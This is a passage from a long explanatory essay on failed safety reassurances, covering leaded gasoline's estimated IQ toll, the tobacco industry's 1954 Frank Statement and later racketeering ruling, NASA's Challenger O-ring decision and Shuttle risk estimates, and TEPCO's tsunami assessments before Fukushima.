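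In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined national blood surveys with records of leaded gasoline use, which let them estimate exposure before the surveys began in 1976. They estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had over 5 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood as young children, a level that health officials had used to identify children with too much lead. They estimated the total loss at about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, with an average loss of nearly six points among people born between 1966 and 1970.

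These figures depend on earlier studies that linked blood lead to IQ, and the children also took in lead from paint and water pipes. In a 2024 paper, the same three researchers tried to isolate gasoline's effect on mental health and estimated that it accounted for about 151 million extra cases of mental disorder in the United States over 75 years. They noted that this estimate assumes lead causes the disorders associated with it. The totals are uncertain, but even a much smaller loss would contradict what the public was told in the 1920s.

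### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

Tobacco companies had less reason than the lead industry to say that the question of harm was open. By 1953 doctors had published studies linking smoking with lung cancer, and newspapers were reporting that cigarette tar gave mice tumours. That December the companies' heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The federal judge Gladys Kessler later dated the companies' conspiracy to this meeting (CNNMoney, 2006). A 1953 document from Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm the companies hired, describes the task: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it."

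The result was the "Frank Statement" of January 1954, the newspaper advertisement whose claims of "no proof" the opening section quoted. It also argued for ignoring alarms in general. In the text given in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the sponsors wrote that critics had blamed tobacco over 300 years for "practically every disease of the human body" and had abandoned the charges one by one. This is the argument from failed warnings again, but here the sponsors compiled the list of warnings about their own product.

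Cigarette companies also cited "distinguished authorities" who doubted the link between smoking and cancer. A few eminent scientists, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, remained unconvinced in the 1950s. However, some of the authorities the companies had in mind accepted that the theory might have merit and were only asking for more research.

### The promises, one by one

The cigarette companies signed a statement saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health". At least one of them had been told otherwise by its own staff. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and wrote that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco toured the United States and Canada, talking to experts inside and outside the industry.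 He reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer.

This does not prove that the executives were lying in January 1954. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, later said that many of them expected the charges to turn out false. But the industry's position became much harder to defend over time. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, described the evidence against smoking as "overwhelming". In 1998 Geoffrey Bible, the chairman of Philip Morris, still said he did not know whether anyone died from smoking. In October 1999 the company acknowledged an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, but a few months later its lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

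The companies also promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They did spend money on research, through a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research, but chose its scientific advisers themselves. None of the original advisers was known to believe that cigarettes cause disease. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired them, testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the council had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He thought animal experiments were relevant only to animals, and the council paid for no studies of disease in human populations. In a 1989 survey of scientists the council funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

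The third promise was to cooperate with public health officials. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, described its actual policy to the institute's president. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the policy had consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this had worked well in court and in politics, but that the public needed more convincing alternative explanations. He suggested the theory that smokers are constitutionally different from nonsmokers.

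The sponsors had described people's health as an interest "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Little told the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow in 1955 that if research found a cancer-causing substance in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". But Rodgman wrote in 1962 that much of Reynolds's data remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material that could be patented. Researchers later searched a federal database of more than 63,000 publications on smoking for papers by 29 leading industry executives and scientists and found fewer than 100.

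Many of these internal documents come from a set of 116 that lawyers for Connecticut compiled to show that the industry had misled people. Because the set was chosen for that purpose, we can't infer from it what most company scientists thought. It does show that several of them had concluded, and put in writing, what their employers were publicly denying.

It is hard to tell how much the advertisement changed smokers' minds. In a Gallup poll of January 1954, the month it appeared, 41 percent of people already said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92 percent. But knowing about the general risk did not always make smokers afraid for themselves. In a 1970 Reynolds study, 68 percent of smokers said that smoking in moderation was safe or that they didn't know whether it was.

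### Filters and "light" cigarettes

While denying that cigarettes caused disease, the companies sold worried smokers supposedly safer ones. Sales of filtered cigarettes rose in the 1950s and 1960s, and brands with low measured tar yields followed. Tar is the sticky residue in smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing compounds. Machines measured the yields by puffing each cigarette in a standard way, and tiny holes in the filter lowered the readings by letting in air that diluted the smoke. Smokers, few of whom knew about the holes, could get more nicotine by puffing harder, smoking more cigarettes, or covering the holes with their fingers or lips.

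The name "light" suggested that the cigarettes were safe, so the companies did not have to claim it outright. Philip Morris recorded a participant in a 1983 focus group who wanted a brand that was "not a slow suicide brand". According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*, Kessler concluded that the companies knew smokers used the low-tar claims as a reason not to quit, and kept making those claims. The campaign opposes the industry and selected the quotations, but they are the judge's own headings.

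Filters may have made some risks worse. *Filter presence and tipping paper color influence consumer perceptions of cigarettes* cites a 2014 Surgeon General's report, which concluded that the risk of some forms of lung cancer had increased over 50 years and that filters had played a part. The paper also found that people still rated unfiltered cigarettes as more dangerous. An anti-smoking lawyer quoted by CNNMoney estimated that roughly 80 percent of American smokers were using light cigarettes when Kessler ruled in 2006.

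### From Congress to court

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a U.S. House committee. Each said he believed nicotine was not addictive, and executives repeated that smoking had not been proved to cause cancer. Like the sponsors of the Frank Statement 40 years earlier, they described their beliefs, which are much harder to disprove than claims about the product.

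The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. Judge Kessler ruled for the government on 17 August 2006. She ordered the companies to publish corrections on five subjects: the harm from smoking, addiction, low-tar brands, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and second-hand smoke. She also banned words such as "light" and "mild" from their marketing. But she wrote that she "unfortunately" could not order the multibillion-dollar payments the government wanted, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

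The companies appealed, arguing among other things that the constitutional right to free speech protected them. The appeal court sent four issues back to Kessler but upheld the finding of liability. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* summarises the court's reasoning that free speech does not cover deliberately false or misleading statements. The first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017 but did not reach shop counters until 2023, according to the timeline in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*.

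### How missing research became a reassurance

Kehoe and the tobacco companies both treated the lack of proof of harm as a reason for confidence. That would have been reasonable if someone had been looking for harm in a way that was likely to find it. The government stopped looking for harm from lead in 1926, and the laboratory that took over depended on the companies and treated people contaminated with lead as normal. Little testified that his council would not study cigarette smoke until someone proved that it caused cancer, and the companies cited that same lack of proof as a reason to keep selling.

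Outside evidence contradicted the makers' reassurances much sooner for cigarettes than for leaded gasoline. In 1957, Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. His successor's January 1964 report made this the government's formal conclusion, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*. After that, the cigarette companies were denying published findings, while the makers of leaded gasoline faced no comparable official conclusion until the 1970s.

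| Reassurance | What happened later | Full years after the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline: Midgley's demonstration, October 1924 | Patterson's challenge, 1965 | 40 |
| | First federal rule to cut the lead in gasoline, 1973 | 49 |
| | United States ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 71 |
| | Last country stops selling it for cars, 2021 | 96 |
| Cigarettes: Frank Statement, January 1954 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 10 |
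| | Philip Morris acknowledges the medical consensus, 1999 | 45 |
| | Kessler's ruling, 2006 | 52 |
| | First court-ordered corrections, 2017 | 63 |

How long the reassurances took to collapse depends on what we count as collapse. The scientific case against the cigarette companies' Frank Statement took about ten years to become official, and the companies kept their public position for another 35. The case against leaded gasoline took almost half a century to become official, and sales continued in some countries for nearly 50 years after that.

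Both industries had promised to stop selling their product if it proved harmful. James Bowling, a vice president of Philip Morris, repeated that promise in 1972, eight years after the Surgeon General's report, and the company went on selling cigarettes. When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce lead in gasoline, the Ethyl Corporation sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm before it could act. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that a significant risk of harm was enough.

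## How did NASA come to put the Space Shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000?

NASA's managers reached 1 in 100,000 by judgment, without calculating it from the failure rates of the Shuttle's parts or from its flight record. By January 1986, that record showed four years of damage to the part whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. The people who knew most about the damage worked for the Shuttle's builders, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster rockets. Engineers at both had put their worries in writing, and on the night before the launch Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly.

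### The joint and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle, and each was a stack of steel cylinders. At each joint, the rim of one cylinder fit into a groove on the next. Two thin rubber O-rings ran around the joint to seal the gap, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. When the booster lit, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap and close it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap the same way.

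Feynman sat on the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers. The Rogers Commission's *The Cause of the Accident* traced the disaster to failed seals in one such joint, between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster.

By the time of the launch, engineers had known for more than eight years that the joint did not work as designed. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, a 1977 test filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint tighter, but it bent the metal apart by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, thought it was serious. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable".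 In January 1978 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, that warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later, and the commission found no reply to it. At this stage NASA's engineers were warning about the joint and Thiokol was giving the reassurance, but by 1986 those roles had reversed.

The gap in the joint widened as the pressure rose, so the rubber O-ring had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal, and cold rubber is stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped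 after ten minutes. A joint in flight had much less time, and Boisjoly had confidence in the seals only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

### How burned rings became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But after the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and would kill the crew if it failed. NASA required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the commission that the boosters had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

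In early 1984 a shuttle came back with more burned rings, and Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still sealed, and NASA kept flying because of this 0.005-inch margin. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a primary ring at a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Thiokol's calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but this one never had, and only the damaged secondary ring had held the gas in.

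Feynman had a low opinion of this reasoning. The formula for erosion came from fitting a line to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what the line predicted. He was harsher about the claim that the rings had "a safety factor of three", which officials had based on a flight where the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry. An engineer would call that a failed design, because the beam was not designed to crack at all, just as the O-rings were not designed to burn.

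NASA and Thiokol had also made the damage more likely. Technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rings were sealing, and from 1984 they used a higher pressure on joints like the one that failed on *Challenger*. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could shoot through them at the rings. At the separate joint around the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage or leakage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first pressure increase and to 88 percent after the second. Managers at both organisations told the commission they had known about the connection. They kept the higher pressure because a weaker test might pass a ring that did not seal.

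After the damage of April 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. On 31 July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Three weeks later the charts for a briefing at NASA headquarters listed the lack of a good secondary seal as the most critical problem and included a statement that it was safe to keep flying.

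### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the launch site to be about 26°F at launch the next morning. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, and Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the call from testimony.

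George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

The engineers' evidence was thin. Boisjoly argued that the most soot had passed the primary rings on the January 1985 flight, at 53°F. Someone replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. The deepest burn in a joint between segments had also occurred at 70°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not.

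Better evidence was already in the files, but the argument had centred on flights with damage and left out those that came back clean. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* prints the two plots together, one of the damaged flights alone and one of all the flights. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Counting only the joints between segments, the commission's list gives these totals:

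| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with burned, heated or leaking seals |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

The seven flights with damage ranged from 53°F to 75°F, so anyone who looked only at those would see little relationship between temperature and damage. This is another case of selection on the outcome. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The higher test pressure doesn't explain the pattern. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

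Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until, Boisjoly said, it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers reversed the recommendation, and Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and the launch could go ahead.

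Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the company was trying to prove that it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Robert Kehoe had demanded the same kind of proof from critics of leaded gasoline. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that even an engineer who was right could not have met that standard. Five of the six joints between segments held the next morning, so a prediction that each joint would fail in the cold would have been wrong for five of them.

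Mulloy and his superior at Marshall did not tell the two officials above them in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if those officials had known all the facts. The commission estimated that the joints were at 31°F when *Challenger* lifted off on 28 January. All seven people on board died.

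### Gamble or habit?

The simple explanation, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the chance, is disputed. In June 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, Feynman said that NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. *Power to Explore*, the official history of Marshall, reports the commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Most of the disagreement is over whether they knew or only should have known, since a manager who should have known about a danger may have sincerely believed there was none.

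In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA sincerely believed the Shuttle was safe to fly. She used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to accept repeated warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. On her account, no one had to make a reckless choice. Each time a flight returned with a scorched O-ring, people accepted slightly more damage as normal, and the next decision to fly was only a small step from the last.

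The two accounts imply different things about what managers said in private. Evidence like that from the tobacco industry, where some companies' scientists wrote that smoking caused cancer while the companies denied it, would support a knowing gamble. The commission's record shows that NASA managers often played down the risk, but they gave much the same reasons in internal reviews as they later gave under oath. In January 1985 Mulloy ordered a recap of every case of ring erosion for the next flight review. The engineers had also accepted the damage for a time. Boisjoly testified that the seals' behaviour in the first 0.17 seconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

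Feynman found a similar slide in standards for the Shuttle's main engines, which had different makers and different problems. Certifiers had started from a rule that test engines must run without failure for twice the time they were approving. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, they set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, a point at which a crack had already been found. Then they decided that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Because the same thing happened in a separate programme, a shared habit is a more likely explanation than a few reckless managers. The habit was not universal at NASA, however. Feynman praised the group that checked the flight software, which used an independent, adversarial team to check the programmers' work and treated any error found in its final tests as very serious.

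Vaughan's account explains the flights from 1981 to 1985 better than it explains the night before Challenger's launch. Launching at 31°F was far outside experience, and the engineers who worked most closely on the O-rings had said so plainly. Still, the testimony does not establish that anyone expected a disaster. Hardy and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said they would have objected if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Lucas had heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. The managers who did know the extent of the opposition had strong reasons not to look harder, including a launch schedule and, in Thiokol's case, a customer who had called the company's advice appalling.

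### Where the numbers came from

NASA officials defended their low risk estimates in a February 1985 safety analysis for missions that would carry a plutonium power supply. They wrote that crewed spaceflight relied on "engineering judgment", whereas uncrewed programmes used numerical probability. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' judgment differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

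NASA could have used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure probabilities of parts and the sequences of events that could follow. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes how NASA preferred to seek reliability through careful design, to the exclusion of quantitative risk analysis. The Apollo Moon programme may have encouraged this preference, because one estimate had given its astronauts only about a 10 percent chance of survival and NASA then lost nobody in space.

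Feynman asked about the main engines as well as the boosters and got answers that were far apart:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were about 30 times as confident as NASA's own, so it is too simple to say that the engineers knew the truth and the managers did not.

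Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. The engineers had fixed many of these faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new serious fault in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each flight, so that meant one new fault in 500 engine-flights. Three engines would triple the risk per flight, but a crew could survive some failures, so he put the risk from undiscovered engine faults alone at 1 in 500 per flight or higher.

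Richard Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the managers' figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the seven who died on Challenger. Joe Sutter, Boeing's former design chief and another member of the Challenger commission, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that the failure of any one of several hundred crucial parts could destroy a Shuttle, while a jetliner has a backup for virtually every part.

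### What 24 safe flights could show

Mulloy had cited 24 successful flights, and a run of successes does count for something. If every flight carries the same risk *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 24 times:

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the shuttle would probably have completed its first 24 flights safely. Someone who thought 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely before the first launch should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. At 95 percent confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only risks worse than about 1 in 9. The loss of *Challenger* on the next flight was much more informative. The full record of 24 successes and one loss is nearly 800 times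 as probable at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

The calculation makes the record look better than it was, because it assumes that the flights were alike. No flight had tested the joints below 53°F, so the 24 successes were very little evidence about a launch at 31°F. Atlantic liners had likewise built up their clean record in years with little ice.

The flights had also provided evidence beyond the number of successes and failures. Feynman argued that a machine with a risk as high as 1 in 100 would have problems and near misses before it killed anyone, and the Shuttle had both. When a flight came back with burned O-rings, NASA's managers counted it as a success, even though the seals had partly failed.

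### The risk in hindsight

In 2011, as the programme was ending, a NASA analyst used the agency's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) drew on what NASA had learned in 30 years. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that Hamlin put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 12 on the first flight and about 1 in 10 on the flights that followed. Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

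If this estimate of 1 in 10 is right, the engineers who told Feynman 1 in 100 were also too optimistic, by a factor of ten. NASA would have had only an 8 percent chance of completing 24 flights without losing a Shuttle, which is some reason to suspect that 1 in 10 is too high. But one loss in 25 flights is reasonably consistent with the estimate, since the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in that many flights would be about 27 percent.

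That model relied heavily on hindsight, since its builders already knew how both lost Shuttles had failed. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimated what a detailed risk assessment would have shown in January 1986, without that knowledge. They found that the true risk was about five times as high as such an assessment would have shown, which puts the assessment's answer near 1 in 50. That estimate would have missed most of the risk, but it would still have been about 2,000 times as high as the managers' figure. The methods could also give very different answers. Among the earlier predictions that Benjamin and colleagues chart, one put the risk at 1 in 35 and another between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

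The redesign after *Challenger* cut the estimated risk by about 40 percent. The estimate later rose by about 80 percent, after NASA stopped using Freon, which Midgley had helped invent, to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. More pieces of foam then broke off and hit the spacecraft. In 2003 one of them punched a hole in the wing of *Columbia*. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry, destroying the Shuttle and killing its crew of seven. By one of the last flights, the estimate had fallen to 1 in 90, according to a presentation on the flight software (Orr, 2015).

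NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 39 percent. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

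## Why was the Fukushima Daiichi plant thought safe from tsunamis?

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s around the highest tsunami on record nearby, which had reached 3.1 metres. It put the first four reactors on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2008, its staff had a calculation in which a tsunami ran up to a height of 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked outside engineers to review the method, but they had not finished when a wave of 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant on 11 March 2011. TEPCO's main warning was a number from a disputed earthquake forecast, which was easier to set aside than the burned O-rings NASA had seen before the *Challenger* disaster.

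### Who assured whom

The American company General Electric designed the reactors and supplied the first one. TEPCO chose the site, ran the plant and told the government in its permit application how large a tsunami to expect. The government approved the application in 1966, and from then on TEPCO and the government could tell the public that the plant met the official standard.

By 2011, the plants' inspector was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had visited in 2007 and concluded that NISA made its decisions independently in practice, though they wanted its independence stated more clearly in law. They also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than the plants were designed to handle, because the plants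 were "considered to be adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures".

Japanese critics call this confidence *anzen shinwa*, the "safety myth". A government-appointed committee adopted the phrase in its final report of July 2012. The Japan Times' *Obsession with a safety myth* (2012) translates the committee as saying that the government and the utilities had thought "they would never ever face such a serious accident". Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks* translates it as saying that they were bound by the notion that severe accidents do not happen "at nuclear plants in our country". Reactor cores had melted abroad, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

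Before the accident, officials had stated the belief that an inquiry later described. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the prime minister, said existing safeguards made a severe accident so unlikely that, in engineering terms, nobody could expect one to happen. It still encouraged utilities to prepare for one, but left the preparations voluntary.

The reassurance also discouraged people from testing it. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the IAEA's director general, officials sometimes left regulations unchanged or did not hold complex emergency drills because they worried the public might conclude that the plants were unsafe. A difficult drill could have shown that the staff had no procedure for losing all electrical power.

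### From 3 metres to 15.7

The plant's design basis for flooding came from a single tsunami, which an earthquake in Chile sent across the Pacific in 1960. It reached 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture as the plant. The designers had no records of tsunamis at the site itself and no evidence of large earthquakes directly offshore, and they took this lack of evidence as support for the figure.

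Short historical records often miss rare tsunamis. If a giant tsunami hits a stretch of coast once in 1,000 years on average, there is about a 90 percent chance that a century of records will not contain one. A plant that runs for 40 years still has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one. According to the IAEA, common practice in the 1960s was to allow for such gaps by taking the largest known earthquake in the region, making it somewhat larger, and assuming it would happen as close to the site as possible. The assessment for the first two reactors did not include that margin.

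TEPCO revised the figure several times, although no Japanese regulation required it to reassess the tsunami hazard.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami recorded at Onahama | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for an earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
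| 11 March 2011 | The actual wave | 14–15 m |

The 2009 estimate is lower than the 2008 one because the two methods assumed earthquakes in different places. The standard method, used in 2009, based its earthquakes on historical tsunamis and assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would generate a tsunami. It therefore left out waves from the nearest part of the Japan Trench, the boundary where one tectonic plate slides under another, and TEPCO's updated seabed maps could not correct this.

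The 2008 trial calculation used a forecast published in 2002 by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. Its scientists counted three great tsunami-generating earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years and saw no reason why the next could not occur anywhere along it, including off Fukushima. That rate implies a chance of about 20 percent of another such earthquake somewhere on the trench within 30 years, and about 6 percent for any particular stretch as long as one such fault. When TEPCO's engineers modelled an earthquake of this type off Fukushima, the calculated run-up reached 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site.

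### What TEPCO did with the number

In June 2008 staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division. They told him that a seawall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. At the end of July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the forecast was a suitable basis for design. TEPCO would keep using the standard method until the society answered.

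Asking for a review was not unreasonable, but TEPCO did nothing about the 15.7-metre figure while it waited. It could have put watertight doors on the electrical equipment rooms or moved some backup power uphill. The only work that followed the 2009 estimate was raising the motors of the seawater cooling pumps for a 6.1-metre wave. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The IAEA also faulted NISA for not requiring prompt action on the higher estimates it knew of.

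Earlier incidents had also given warning that floods could disable a plant. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and water entered the room housing a reactor's emergency power system. A storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. According to Japan's parliamentary inquiry, TEPCO and the regulators had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all its power. Nobody seriously disputed what such a wave would do, but there was disagreement about whether one would come.

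### How the flood melted three reactors

Three of the six reactors were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. They shut down automatically, which stopped the chain reaction. But reactor fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay, and water has to carry that heat away. Three hours after shutdown, the fuel still produces heat at about 1 percent of full power.

The earthquake had cut the power lines to the plant, so the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. The seawalls, built for a 5.5-metre tsunami, stopped the first wave, which was 4 to 5 metres high. About ten minutes later the second wave went over them and into the buildings.

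The plant had 13 emergency generators so that if one failed, another could take over. This protects against separate faults. If each of a reactor's two generators failed to start one time in 50, independently of the other, both would fail together only one time in 2,500. But the failures were not independent in the flood, which disabled nearly all of the generators at once. Most of them needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the seawater pumps. Two air-cooled generators were undamaged, but the switchgear connecting them to the reactors was in a flooded basement. Only one generator, on higher ground by Unit 6, kept running. It eventually allowed the operators to cool Units 5 and 6, which were already shut down for maintenance.

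Batteries were supposed to keep the instruments and valves working for eight hours after a loss of power. In Units 1, 2 and 4, the water also reached the battery systems, and the control rooms lost their readings within about 15 minutes.

Unit 1 lost its cooling first. Its condenser could turn steam back into water and return it to the reactor by gravity. Just before the tsunami, the operators had shut it off, following a procedure meant to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. When the power failed, they could not tell whether it was working, and valves inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor, had closed automatically. Their remaining option was to pump in water with fire engines, which would work only if the pressure in the reactor fell below 8 bar. At 20:07 it was still near 70 bar. The fire engines began injecting water at 04:00 the next day, about 12 and a half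 hours after the plant lost power.

By then the water in the reactor had boiled away and exposed the fuel. The hot metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam, which gave off more heat and produced hydrogen. The fuel melted, and rising pressure and temperature opened leaks in the containment. Hydrogen collected in the building and exploded on the afternoon of 12 March. In Units 2 and 3, pumps driven by the reactors' own steam ran well beyond the four hours they were designed for, but they eventually stopped and those cores melted too. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

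TEPCO had carried out probabilistic risk assessments of the plant since the early 1990s, a kind of calculation NASA's managers had done without. But the assessments did not include flooding, a long loss of power, or trouble at several reactors at once. Assessments in other countries also normally left out trouble at several reactors. A low accident probability from such an assessment covers only the kinds of accidents included in it.

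The plant's resistance to the earthquake is a partial exception to this record of failure. The reactor buildings shook much harder than the designers had allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety equipment, and credited generous design margins. There was no similar margin for flooding. Shaking a strong building 20 percent harder than expected may do it little harm, but a wave only slightly higher than the ground can flood every basement.

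### What the inquiries concluded

The parliamentary commission, known as NAIIC, reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and concluded that the industry had in effect captured its regulator, whose officials often knew less than the companies they supervised. The IAEA's 2015 report is milder about motives. It says operators, regulators and the government all accepted a "basic assumption" that the plants were robust and did not challenge it. The two reports also differ on the earthquake, as NAIIC would not rule out that the shaking had damaged Unit 1 before the water arrived.

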